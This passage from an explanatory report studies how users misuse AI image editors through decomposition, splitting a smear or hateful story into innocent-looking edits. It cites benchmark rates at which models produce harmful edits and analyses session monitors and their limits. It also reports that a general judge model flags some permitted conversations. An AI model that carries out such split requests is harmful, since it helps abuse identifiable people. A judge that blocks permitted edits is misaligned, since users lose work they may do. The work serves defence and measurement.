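The Guardian ran its test after a real case in France. A left-wing deputy had posted a photo of a woman crossing a street. In September 2026, Julien Odoul, a member of parliament for the far-right National Rally, replied with an altered version that removed her headscarf and replaced her long dress with a sleeveless top and trousers. He captioned it "Liberté française!" The woman was not a public figure, according to SmarterArticles. A Green deputy filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor.

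Odoul's point was about headscarves in general, and he could have made it without using an identifiable private woman. He could call this political comment, which a rule for detectors does need to protect, but an exemption for any picture with a political message would give people like her no protection. A narrower exemption would cover only pictures that comment on the target's own public role. It would allow a drawing of a transport minister asleep at the wheel of a bus, but not a realistic, dated picture of the same minister accepting an envelope of cash, because viewers could take that as evidence of a real crime.

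Odoul also disclosed that he had used AI. A clear label would probably weaken the smear of Dana, which works only if people believe the picture. It would protect the woman in the street much less, because a picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is false. A detector should therefore treat a request for a visible AI label as evidence against deception, but not as an excuse for degrading content.

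The laws protect some other purposes. The British Act has a defence for preventing or detecting crime, and the Take It Down Act exempts good-faith disclosures to police, in legal proceedings, for medical or educational purposes, and to report unlawful content. These American exceptions cover sharing a picture that already exists. A journalist exposing the smear of Dana needs to show the original fake, perhaps with her face blurred, and has little need for a new one. So when someone asks a generator for an edit, news or evidence will more often justify hiding or annotating something than adding incriminating details. Reconstructions are an exception. A lawyer may want to illustrate a witness's account of a crash, for example, but would want the picture labelled as a reconstruction.

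### A rule in four parts

These cases suggest a rule that a reviewer could apply to a whole series. A series counts as abuse if all four of the following are true:

1. **Identifiable person.** The pictures show a real person whom others could recognise.
2. **No sign of consent.** Nothing available to the provider suggests that this person agreed to this use.
3. **Cumulative effect.** A reasonable person who saw the requests and pictures together would expect them to sexualise or seriously humiliate the target, cause serious fear or distress, or damage the target's reputation with a false story, if other people saw them.
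4. **No protected purpose.** Nothing available to the provider suggests satire of a public role, news reporting, evidence or another legitimate use that needs these pictures.

The third part adopts the British reasonable-person test but bases it on what the provider knows instead of what the user knows. The word "serious" sets a minimum severity, much as the courts have done, and excludes unflattering jokes. The rule covers a harmful set as well as step-by-step editing because the provider considers the pictures together. It also applies before publication, although the provider then has to imagine what would happen if the pictures circulated.

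The table applies the rule to Dana and to her innocent twin. The twin appears twice because the result depends on what the designer has given the provider.

| Part | Smear | Leaflet, with only the five requests | Leaflet, with a release and a campaign brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No sign of consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cumulative effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
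| No protected purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts as abuse? | Yes | Yes, wrongly | No |

The middle column shows a false alarm, which is unavoidable because the designer's input is identical to the abuser's. A provider could ask for evidence of consent or purpose before it treats the designer as an abuser. The abuser could lie, but would have to invent a charity or forge Dana's signature. That is harder than typing five ordinary requests, and it leaves a record to check if Dana complains.

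### Can a rule work without knowing intent?

One objection is that abuse depends on intent, and nobody can infer intent from a request for a date stamp. The US stalking offence requires proof of intent for good reason, since the same act can be cruel or innocent. A company that guesses at users' motives will sometimes accuse people who meant no harm, and it may be wrong most often about users whose humour or language its reviewers don't understand.

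The objection is right about intent, but the rule does not depend on it. The third part concerns the effect a reasonable person would expect, which reviewers can judge from the pictures, much as those for *Seeing the Edit* did. The British Act also shows that a legal system can apply such a standard to harassment, even with criminal penalties. Pausing an edit or asking a question is much milder than convicting someone, so a provider that does either has less need to prove intent. Permanent bans and reports to the police are closer to an accusation and should require more evidence.

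One drawback of relying on foreseeable effects is that people disagree about what is foreseeable. A reviewer who thinks only of nudity will see no serious effect in removing a hijab, as ChatGPT apparently did not at first. Reviewers may also lack facts that make an edit harmful. A glass in Dana's hand is more harmful if she is a teacher, and more so if she is recovering from alcoholism. A reviewer could infer that she teaches from the pupils in the fourth edit, but could not learn about her recovery from anything in the session. Written examples of non-sexual harm would help reviewers who think only of nudity. When reviewers lack facts about Dana's health, the provider may have to wait for her to complain, because the alternative is to collect health information about people who have never used its service.

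## Why checking each request alone is not enough

A reviewer needs to see the whole series to apply the four-part rule, but a single-request filter checks only one request at a time. A better filter would catch some of the abuse missed as a result, but even a perfect single-request filter would miss some.

### The formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition formally. A user has a harmful goal *h* and splits it into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, such that:

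- *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ together achieve *h*
- no single *q*ᵢ achieves *h*

In the Dana case, *k* is 5 and *h* is a picture that passes for a dated record of a teacher drinking at work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the same two conditions.

The idea is older than image editing by conversation. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter can check whether each answer from a language model is permitted, but not what the user will build from several of them. For example, a user could request the functions of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, in separate conversations, get code that is harmless each time, and join the pieces afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues add that this works only if the user knows how the parts fit together. That is an obstacle for someone who can't program, but hardly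 one for a person who wants to smear Dana and only has to imagine the picture. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes a similar argument and concludes that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users.

The ransomware author assembles the pieces of code where the filter can't inspect the result, whereas in stepwise image editing the generator combines the parts, because each edit starts from a picture that already contains the earlier ones. So whether the request for a date stamp "achieves *h*" by itself depends on whether the check receives the picture as well as the text of the request.

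A harmful set of images is closer to the ransomware case because the user combines the images outside the generator. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes the same pattern in questions to text models.

### What no single-request filter can do

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that when abusers and ordinary users make the same request, better classification of that request cannot separate them. Dana's second request, to lay her head on a desk, is an example. People might want such a picture for a joke about Monday mornings or a poster about exam stress. Suppose the request appears in 2% of abusive series and 2% of innocent ones, and that one series in a thousand is abusive, as in the earlier example. Among a million series, 20 abusive ones and 19,980 innocent ones contain the request. A filter that blocks it is right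 in 20 of 20,000 cases, or 0.1%. This is the same as the share of all series that are abusive, so the request is no evidence of abuse.

In general, let *p* be the base rate, *a* the share of abusive series that contain the request, and *b* the share of innocent series that contain it. If a filter flags every series with that request, then

precision = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When *a* equals *b*, they cancel and the precision is *p*. The formula doesn't depend on the filter, so a larger model or more training data would not change the result. If every request were equally common in both kinds of series, a single-request filter would have an AUC of 0.5.

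A filter does better when a request appears in a larger share of abusive series than of innocent ones. If the request appeared in 20% of abusive series and still in 2% of innocent ones, a filter that blocked it would be right in 200 of 20,180 cases. That is about 1%, ten times better than when the shares are equal but still low. A detector could make good use of such weak evidence by combining it with evidence from other requests, but only if it had a record of them.

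A filter that cannot tell attack requests from ordinary ones can still stop some abuse by blocking requests at random. If it blocks one request in ten, a five-step series gets through about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It therefore interrupts about 41% of both smears and leaflets, and anyone it blocks can ask again. For this reason, Sun and colleagues compare how often a defence blocks attack requests with how often it blocks ordinary users' requests for the same thing. If the ratio of these rates is 1, the defence has not separated the two groups, even if it has stopped many attacks.

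Abusers choose their own wording, so if a service blocks the requests that are typical of abuse, those who persist have a reason to use requests that innocent users make too. This brings *a* closer to *b*, although the two shares may rarely be equal in practice because many abusers ask openly for what they want, as the Grok cases showed. Overlap between abusive and innocent requests is easy to find in text. Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly, split them into requests that each look acceptable, and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same functionality. Nobody seems to have made a similar collection for images, so the 2% in the example is a guess.

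### Output failures and context failures

A check on a single request is limited to what it receives, but an image in that request can show much of what earlier requests in the series changed. It therefore helps to distinguish two ways a check can miss abuse.

An *output failure* happens when the check lets through an abusive picture, such as the last one in a series that gradually undresses someone. A better output filter would catch it, because the evidence is in the picture itself.

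In a *context failure*, no picture is abusive by itself, and the harm is visible only alongside the other pictures or facts from outside the series. Harmful sets, including the hateful picture stories that Leng and colleagues studied, cause this kind of failure, and a better filter for single pictures would not help.

The five-step smear of Dana falls in between, because a good output filter could recognise the last picture as a fabricated record but could not distinguish it from the leaflet.

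Providers could probably prevent many output failures. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Google's and OpenAI's systems mostly allowed neutral edits of unsafe pictures but usually blocked harmful instructions applied to safe pictures. Yet OpenAI's own moderation tool gave the first combination a higher average risk score (0.195) than the second (0.113). So a warning signal was available, and the systems either did not use it or gave it little weight.

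OpenAI's system allowed only 14.8% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, against 70.4% for unsafe political ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because nudity detection is a mature field. If they are right, classifiers for other kinds of abuse could bring similar gains. But stricter picture checks can also block legitimate edits. Both systems already blocked about a fifth of requests to hide or anonymise sensitive content in unsafe pictures, an edit a journalist might need before publishing the fake of Dana.

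### The same outcome by four routes

*UniSAFE*, published in March 2026, tests whether splitting a request makes output failures more likely. Its main strength is that Lee and colleagues kept the intended unsafe picture the same and varied only how a user asks for it. They began with short descriptions of unsafe elements, 20 for each of 15 subcategories of harm. A language model worked each element into a plausible scene, and after human review 781 intended pictures remained. (A table in the appendix adds up to 862.) The benchmark asks for each picture in four ways:

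- a text prompt that describes the whole picture
- one edit to a harmless picture
- an instruction that combines two harmless pictures
- a text prompt for a harmless picture, followed by three edits

The table gives the share of attempts that produced an unsafe picture. Refusals count as safe.

| Model | Text prompt | Single edit | Two pictures combined | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
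| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not supported | 53.9% |

Three AI models judged every result, and the published rates average their verdicts. To check those verdicts, three people rated the severity of a sample of up to 1,650 pictures and 1,890 text answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with the AI judges' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. That figure compares 20 averages, one for each combination of tested model and task. It shows that the judges can identify the riskier models and tasks, but not how often they are right about an individual picture. The comparison between one prompt and four turns depends on the averages. Four turns raised the risk for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 and lowered it for Qwen-Image, according to all three judges and the human raters.

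Splitting a request into turns therefore does not always help the user. GPT-5 produced the most unsafe pictures when it combined two images. Qwen-Image did so when it simply received a description of the whole picture. The results make more sense if the rate is broken into two parts:

unsafe rate = share of requests not refused × share of those that give the unsafe picture

Splitting a request can make the model less likely to refuse, because each step looks less suspicious. It can also make the final image less likely to come out as intended, because every extra edit is another chance for the model to misunderstand or lose a detail. Qwen-Image refused nothing, so splitting could only lower the success rate. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* similarly found that splitting text questions lowers the success rate when the model would have answered directly. GPT-5 and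 Gemini 2.5 do refuse some requests, and for them avoiding refusals apparently helped more than the extra edits hurt.

The second share also explains why some weak models look safe. OmniGen2, an openly available model, produced unsafe pictures for 55.8% of text prompts but only 17.4% of four-turn edits. For SEED-X, the figures were 57.8% and 23.0%. Neither model has a working safety filter. Lee and colleagues suspect that such models often fail to parse the more complex instructions and produce arbitrary pictures, which tend to be harmless. A provider that tests its model this way should report refusals and failed edits separately, because a model that gets better at editing could otherwise appear to have become less safe.

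Two features of the benchmark affect how the comparison applies to split requests. First, the text prompts already place the unsafe element in a plausible scene. Blunter requests might be refused more often, which would make the advantage of splitting larger than the table suggests. Second, the individual turns may be less innocent than intended. The human reviewers checked that each sequence could lead to the intended picture, but their criteria did not include whether each instruction was harmless by itself. In one illustrative example, the last instruction has one person lunge at another, which a prompt filter might well block. Some sequences may therefore not meet the formal definition of decomposition.

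*UniSAFE* also cannot measure context failures. The judges received all four pictures but had to base their verdict on the last one. The unsafe elements had to be recognisable without any surrounding story, which rules out most harm of the kind done to Dana, because a glass, a desk or a dented car is not unsafe in itself. The benchmark does include forged documents and fabricated events, but it describes fabricated events mainly in terms of politics, public figures, and medical or financial news.

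### Newer models

No published test appears to have repeated this four-way comparison on the image models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which divided harmful edits between the text and an extra picture within a single request. Three people checked that neither part revealed the whole edit, so these cases match the formal definition more closely than the *UniSAFE* sequences do. The test has 766 cases in ten categories of harm. In the table, the last column is the middle column divided by the first.

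| Model | Requests not refused | Requests that gave a high-risk edit | Success when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 68.3% | 62.1% | 91% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 76.1% | 71.5% | 94% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 92.2% | 74.0% | 80% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 91.4% | 62.0% | 68% |

GPT Image 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro produced harmful results equally often, even though GPT Image 2 refused far more requests. GPT Image 2 almost always succeeded with the requests it accepted, while Qwen refused few but failed at many of those it accepted. If Alibaba improved Qwen's editing without changing what it refuses, its share of harmful results could rise towards 90%.

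These rates are about twice the 31.3% for GPT-5's four-turn edits, but this is not evidence that models have become less safe, because the cases, the method of splitting and the scoring all differ. Rates also vary widely between kinds of harm. GPT Image 2 let through 2% of requests in one category and all of them in another, so a provider's overall rate is a poor guide to how well it protects people from a particular form of abuse.

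Other recent evidence gives little reason to think newer models have solved the problem. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated tests from the spring in which they asked six image generators for election disinformation, and found real safety improvements at only one company. Those tests concern elections rather than private individuals, but a fake election picture, like the smear of Dana, works by making people believe in an event that never happened. Leng and colleagues also found that newer models were more likely than their predecessors to complete hateful picture stories.

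Better editing will probably make the problem harder. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details when a user changes its setting, style or composition. This removes some of the errors that used to spoil a long series of edits, which helps someone making a leaflet but also someone using the edits to abuse a person. OpenAI built the model's safeguards on the same foundations as Images 2.0 and added protections for new risks. It is not known whether the added protections make up for the better editing.

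Ye and colleagues also tested a remedy. A model first works out the complete edit from a request's text and all its pictures together, and the system then checks that edit against the safety rules. This substantially increased the share of split requests that the defences rejected. It worked because everything needed to recognise the harm arrived in the same request. The three pictures in Dana's harmful set would arrive in separate requests, so when the user asked for the car, the check would also need a record of the shop counter and the desk.

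## Reading the whole session

A session monitor keeps the record that a check on one request lacks. It sits between the user and the image generator, and it consults a judge before the generator makes each new picture. The judge is usually a language model that also accepts images. In Dana's case, the third turn would go like this:

1. The user asks for a dented car behind her.
2. The monitor gathers the uploaded photo, the two earlier prompts, the two pictures the generator returned and the new request.
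3. It sends all of this to the judge in order, along with the written rule for deciding whether a series is abuse.
4. The judge answers "allow" or "stop" and gives its evidence.
5. After "allow", the generator makes the picture, which joins the record for the fourth turn. After "stop", it makes nothing.

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a workable format for the third and fourth steps. Its judge receives an instruction, a list of policies, and the conversation, with each turn labeled by speaker and each picture numbered. It returns separate verdicts on the user and the assistant, with reasons. Separate verdicts would suit image generators too, because a generator can return a degrading picture that the user didn't ask for.

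The judge has to decide before the new picture exists, so it must predict how the request will change the previous one. Checking the finished picture is still useful for catching wrong predictions.

It is unclear whether any large provider reviews whole sessions for abuse of one person. The monitor for OpenAI's Images 2.5 checks "all text and image input provided to the image generation tool", which might include earlier turns, but the company doesn't mention judging the session as a whole.

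### A test on hateful picture stories

The most relevant test of a session monitor is the *Innocent Panels* study by Leng and colleagues. They started with 4,151 posts collected from 4chan's politics board over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators independently picked out posts whose meaning depended on combining at least two elements, which left 217. The team kept the 64 that demeaned a social group or a vulnerable population, then dropped nine that sexualised or exploited minors, leaving 55 stories. Fifty attack a social group, and five are cruel versions of children's stories.

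The team rewrote each story as two to five image prompts, each describing a fairly ordinary scene. Using two languages (English and Chinese) and three visual styles produced 330 configurations. They ran each configuration three times on each of five image generators, for 4,950 attempts, and resubmitted any refused prompt once, unchanged. The generators completed 4,717 sets of pictures, and human annotators judged whether each set was hateful as a whole.

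| Generator | Attempts that failed | Completed sets judged hateful | English only | Chinese only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

The percentages in the third column leave out failed attempts. If those count as safe, 79% to 94% of all attempts still produced a hateful story. The generators had the earlier turns in context throughout, so access to the whole session was not enough to make them refuse.

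The two lower figures reflect garbled text rather than better safety. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 often failed to write Chinese legibly, and some stories lose their meaning when a sign or speech bubble is unreadable. Their rates were about 33 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English, which suggests that roughly a third of the stories depend on text in the pictures.

For the detection tests, Leng and colleagues used pictures from the three generators that handled both languages well. They took one hateful set from each configuration that had one, 969 in total. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to every story, changing as little as possible, and generated 990 harmless sets under the same conditions. The hunter and the park ranger mentioned earlier are one such pair. Because the same groups and settings appear in both the hateful and harmless sets, a detector can't do well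 just by reacting to who is in the picture.

Existing detectors received the finished pictures either joined into one tall image or as an ordered set, depending on which format each accepts. Each table cell shows recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Type | One joined image | Ordered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General | 66.7%, 3.1% | 67.5%, 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 51.5%, 1.1% | 48.9%, 0.6% |
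| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | Not tested | 25.9%, 0.4% |
| Q16 | Dedicated safety model | 34.9%, 8.1% | Not tested |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Dedicated safety model | 7.3%, 1.0% | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated safety model | Not tested | 1.4%, 0.0% |
| LlavaGuard | Dedicated safety model | 0.0%, 0.0% | Not tested |

The best general model missed about a third of the hateful stories, while the best dedicated model missed about two thirds and had the most false alarms. The very low false-positive rates at the bottom of the table mean little, since a detector that flags almost nothing will rarely flag anything by mistake.

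Leng and colleagues then built monitors around Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the strongest of these models. The first uses only prompts. Each time the user submits a prompt, the model receives it with all the earlier ones, and the monitor ends the session if the model judges them hateful. This monitor, used earlier to illustrate recall and precision, had 97.3% recall on 110 hateful sequences and two false alarms on 110 harmless ones.

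The second monitor is for sessions that start with a picture the user uploads. The judge receives that picture and all the prompts so far. This task is harder because the picture replaces the opening prompt and may contain something that no later prompt mentions. The judge caught 92.6% of the 969 hateful stories and flagged none of the 990 harmless ones.

For platforms that have only the finished pictures, the team asked the same model to describe the story before judging it. Recall was 80.2% when the pictures were joined into one image, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and 76.6% when they were given as an ordered set, with no false positives. The team also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets. This raised its recall from 25.9% to 78.9%, but its false-positive rate rose to 5.9%.

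One model caught about 67% of the stories when it judged finished pictures directly, 77% to 80% when it described them first, and 97% when it read the prompts. The test sets were not identical, but most of the improvement seems to come from changes in the judge's input and task. Prompts have an advantage in this test because a judge can read an insult in them before the generator draws it. None of the monitors used the prompts together with the generator's later pictures, so the full design in the numbered steps is untested.

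### How certain is the 97.3%?

If the 110 hateful sequences were independent cases, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 92% to 99% for recall and 0.5% to 6.4% for the false-positive rate. But the 110 sequences are 55 stories in two languages, and a judge that misjudges a story in English will often misjudge it in Chinese. If the second language added no information, the intervals would widen to about 89% to 99% for recall and 0.3% to 10% for the false-positive rate.

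The problem is worse for the monitor with no false alarms. Its 990 test cases are 55 harmless stories in 18 versions each (three generators, two languages and three styles). Zero false alarms in 990 independent cases would be good evidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%, but if the judge tends to treat all versions of a story alike, the result rules out only rates above about 5%. For a provider with a million innocent sessions a day, those limits correspond to about 3,000 and 50,000 false alarms a day.

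The stories are also fairly similar. All of them come from one forum, one team wrote all the prompts, and 43 of the 55 target Black people, East Asians or Jewish people. In a further test on 25 stories that were not in its training data, the trained Qwen model had a recall of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%, only slightly worse than on the full test. It had apparently learned more than the particular stories it was trained on, though the 25 came from the same forum.

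### Prompts, pictures and their cost

At the prices in two studies, a short text check costs at most about a fiftieth as much as a picture. In *The Oversight Gap*, a study of text monitors, Xu (2026) ran about 27,000 short judgements for roughly $6, or about $0.0002 each. Yang and colleagues paid between $0.011 and $0.039 per picture to the commercial editing services they tested. These services took 6 to 18 seconds per picture on average, and a check before each picture would add to that wait. A provider could instead run the check while the picture is being generated and withhold the picture if the request fails, but it would then pay to generate the pictures it withholds.

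Checking the images as well as the prompts takes more compute, but the images can show details that the prompts don't specify. For example, when the user asks for a glass in Dana's hand, the generator may draw water or wine.

The wording of a request is an unreliable guide even when the intent is harmful. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's system refused every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation tool scored both texts the same. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular keywords triggered the refusals. The share of harmful instructions that the system blocked also fell from 81.6% to 68.5% when the pictures were everyday ones unrelated to any risk category, as most photos of private people are.

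If the judge receives every picture at every turn, it reads one picture before the first edit, two before the second, and so on, for a total of 15 readings over five turns and 210 over twenty. For stepwise editing, the provider could send only the original photo, the latest picture and all the prompts. This cuts the totals to 9 and 39 and should lose little information, since each picture builds on the last. For a harmful set, the judge needs every picture, perhaps at reduced size.

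Whether to join the pictures into one image matters less. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite didn't describe the pictures first, it had almost the same recall either way but more false alarms with joined images. When it did describe them first, joining them gave slightly higher recall. Joining lets a provider use older classifiers that accept only one image, but it can make small writing unreadable, which is a problem when the incriminating detail is a date stamp. An ordered set of separate images seems the better default if the judge accepts multiple images.

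Asking the judge to describe the pictures first raised recall by 9 to 14 percentage points and added one paragraph of generated text to each check. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that asking a judge to give reasons with its verdict changed F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by less than two points. Describing the pictures may help because the judge has to connect them before it decides.

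### Full history or summary

Long histories can make a judge less accurate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three language models on dialogues of 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In dialogues where the questions never became harder, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% when a verified summary replaced it. The models were answering questions rather than monitoring anyone, and five edits of Dana's photo are well below the length at which accuracy began to fall. Still, a good result on stories of two to five panels is weak evidence about a session with fifty edits.

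An unverified summary can lose or distort important details. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model lost 60% of the facts in its context when a summary shortened the text by a factor of about 37. The paper also tested repeated summaries of an 88-turn conversation containing 20 unusual project decisions. When details were lost, the decisions drifted towards ordinary defaults, with no sign that anything had changed. A summary of Dana's session could fail in the same way by recording the car and the pupils as "background details added". Prompts are short, so a provider should probably keep them word for word and save space on pictures instead.

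Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tested a compromise for text conversations that keeps the user's messages and drops the assistant's replies. This cut the input by about 94%, but its effect on recall depended heavily on the judge. After training on the shortened format, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8%, while LlamaGuard's fell from 75.1% to at most 24.5%. Qwen3Guard's recall was only 33.6% when the messages were in a numbered list instead of a list with hyphens. The comparison reports recall without false-positive rates, so a judge that flagged more conversations would look better. A provider that shortens its records needs to test the exact format it will use, on innocent sessions as well as abusive ones.

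*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a signal that takes less computation. Software converts the user's stated aim and a running summary into lists of numbers, then measures the distance between them, from 0 for perfect agreement to 2 for opposite meanings. The framework treats this as a weak signal and never stops a session on it alone. That caution seems right, because someone smearing Dana need not state an aim, and the leaflet session would drift just as far.

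### An outside judge or the generator itself

The generator already has the session in its context, so it could act as the judge without a second model. Leng and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.1 Image on 100 sets of pictures, and its accuracy was 68%. It often made or edited a picture instead of answering, and they counted every unusable reply as an error, so the figure partly reflects failures to follow the format. An outside judge requires an extra call per turn, but it gives usable answers, and a provider can use the same one with several generators.

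The outside judge can be a general model or one trained for the job. Huang and colleagues compared the two on 330 conversations that included pictures. In 170 of them, the user pursued a harmful goal in steps. GPT-5-mini detected 60.6% of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.1% and Llama Guard 4 only 7.7%. LLaVAShield, a much smaller model that the team trained, detected 91.8% with no false alarms.

This comparison probably makes the trained model look better than it is. Most of the harmless conversations came from a separate collection and were not matched to the harmful ones, so a model could learn to recognise the collection instead of the harm. The general models are also from 2025. The assistants in the test replied in text, so the result may not hold for image sessions.

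A second result matters more for the four-part rule. Huang and colleagues took 50 conversations that both GPT-5-mini and LLaVAShield had flagged, and removed the violated policies from the judge's list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". GPT-5-mini still flagged the user in 30% of the conversations, while LLaVAShield, which had been trained on similar examples, never did. A general model may therefore apply a different standard of abuse from the provider's. For instance, it might block an adult's request to edit their own photo to show them in swimwear, even if the provider allows it.

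### Dana's five turns

Suppose the monitor has the original photo, all the prompts and all the earlier pictures, and the generator has drawn wine in the glass. The third part of the rule is whether the series would seriously harm the target if others saw it. The table shows what the judge could reasonably conclude about this at each turn.

| Turn | New request | What the record suggests | Serious cumulative effect? |
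|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A glass in her hand | A woman with a drink | No |
| 2 | Her head on a desk | She is tired, ill or drunk | Unlikely |
| 3 | A dented car behind her | She may have crashed after drinking | Arguable |
| 4 | Pupils in the room | She is a teacher, drunk in front of children | Yes |
| 5 | A date stamp | The scene is a record of a real day | Yes, more strongly |

A monitor that reads only the prompts would flag the session later, if at all, because no prompt mentions alcohol. The turn that should trigger a stop depends on how the provider weighs the accumulating evidence against the harm a mistake would cause.

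The designer's session would produce the same table, down to the date stamp.

The hateful stories are easier to judge than Dana's case because many of them put the insult into words, as with the hunter's remark. When they don't, the judge can still use common knowledge of racist stereotypes, which language models learn from their training text. No training text covers a private grudge against Dana. A monitor might recognise drunkenness in front of pupils, since everyone knows why that is damaging, but it would miss harm that depends on a private fact such as her recovery from alcoholism.

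The Delft study of Grok is closer in one respect, since its model classified real requests about real people and compared the pictures before and after each edit. The figures in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* imply that the model wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the conversations that the researchers did not count as abuse. That is close to the prompt-only monitor's 1.8%, so a low false-positive rate may be achievable outside a laboratory test. But the Delft model was used to detect openly sexual requests, which are much easier to recognise than a smear.

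In *Innocent Panels*, a judge catches more when it can use the whole session, and this part of the result carries over best. Recall on smears of private people could be much lower than 97.3%.

For the leaflet problem, Xu uses a standard result from statistics to state the limit for any monitor, however capable:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of innocent sessions that pass. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of abusive and innocent sessions differ. It is 0 if both kinds of session produce the same records equally often and 1 if no record could come from both. For Dana and her twin it is 0, so balanced accuracy can be at most 50%, the same as guessing.

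More information raises the limit. Suppose 40% of leaflet designers upload a signed release and no abusers do. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.4 and the limit is 70%, which a monitor reaches by flagging every session without a release. If 10% of abusers forge a release, the limit falls to 65%.

Monitors also need to be told how to use the information they have. Xu tested whether monitors could detect that an assistant had revealed one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, a 20-line program scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models exactly what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. In another, six models received the correct stored value. They averaged 68.2% without a rule for comparing it with the assistant's answer and 100% with one. Models asked to imagine the missing information still scored at chance.

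An instruction to "consider whether the person might have consented" is therefore unlikely to help. The judge will probably do better if told to check whether the session contains a release, whether the release names the person in the photo, and whether it covers a realistic picture of her drunk at work.

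## Adding up evidence and choosing when to step in

At each turn, a session monitor has to decide whether to allow the next picture based on everything in the session so far. In the Dana case, every request adds evidence, but no single request is enough on its own. Statisticians developed a method for this kind of problem in the 1940s, for factory inspectors who test one item at a time and want to stop testing as soon as they have enough evidence.

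### Multiplying the ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a request is the share of abusive series that contain it divided by the share of innocent series that contain it. A request that appears in 20% of abusive series and 2% of innocent ones has a ratio of 10. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of innocence.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* multiplies the ratios as the requests arrive. After each request it does one of three things:

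- flag the series if the product is at least (1 − β)/α
- clear the series if the product is at most β/(1 − α)
- otherwise wait for the next request

Here α is the false-alarm rate the provider tolerates, and β is the share of abusive series it is willing to miss. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.9/0.001 = 900 and the lower limit is about 0.1.

The table applies the test to Dana with invented ratios. The desk request has a ratio of 3 here, though it was 1 in an earlier example. The last column again assumes that one series in a thousand is abusive, so the odds of abuse start at 1 to 999 and are multiplied by the product of the ratios.

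| Turn | Request | Ratio | Product | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A glass in her hand | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | Her head on a desk | 3 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | A dented car behind her | 4 | 24 | 2.3% |
| 4 | Pupils in the room | 6 | 144 | 13% |
| 5 | A date stamp | 7 | 1,008 | 50% |

For both the smear and the leaflet, the product first exceeds the limit of 900 at the fifth request. Even with only one false alarm per thousand innocent series, a flagged series has only about a 50% chance of being abusive at this base rate. If only one series in ten thousand were abusive, the same product of 1,008 would mean a 9% chance of abuse.

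However long an innocent series runs, the chance that its product ever reaches 900 is at most 1 in 900, so the provider can check after every request without raising the chance of a false alarm above that limit. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average. This matters because each extra observation is another request, which usually gives the abuser another picture.

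The same trade-off arises in computer security. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) is about detecting attackers who probe many internet addresses to find a vulnerable server. Faster detection limits the damage, but the system must not accuse harmless computers. Scanners are easier to detect in one way, because a scanner does much the same thing over and over, while each of the five requests about Dana is different.

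### Requests that belong together

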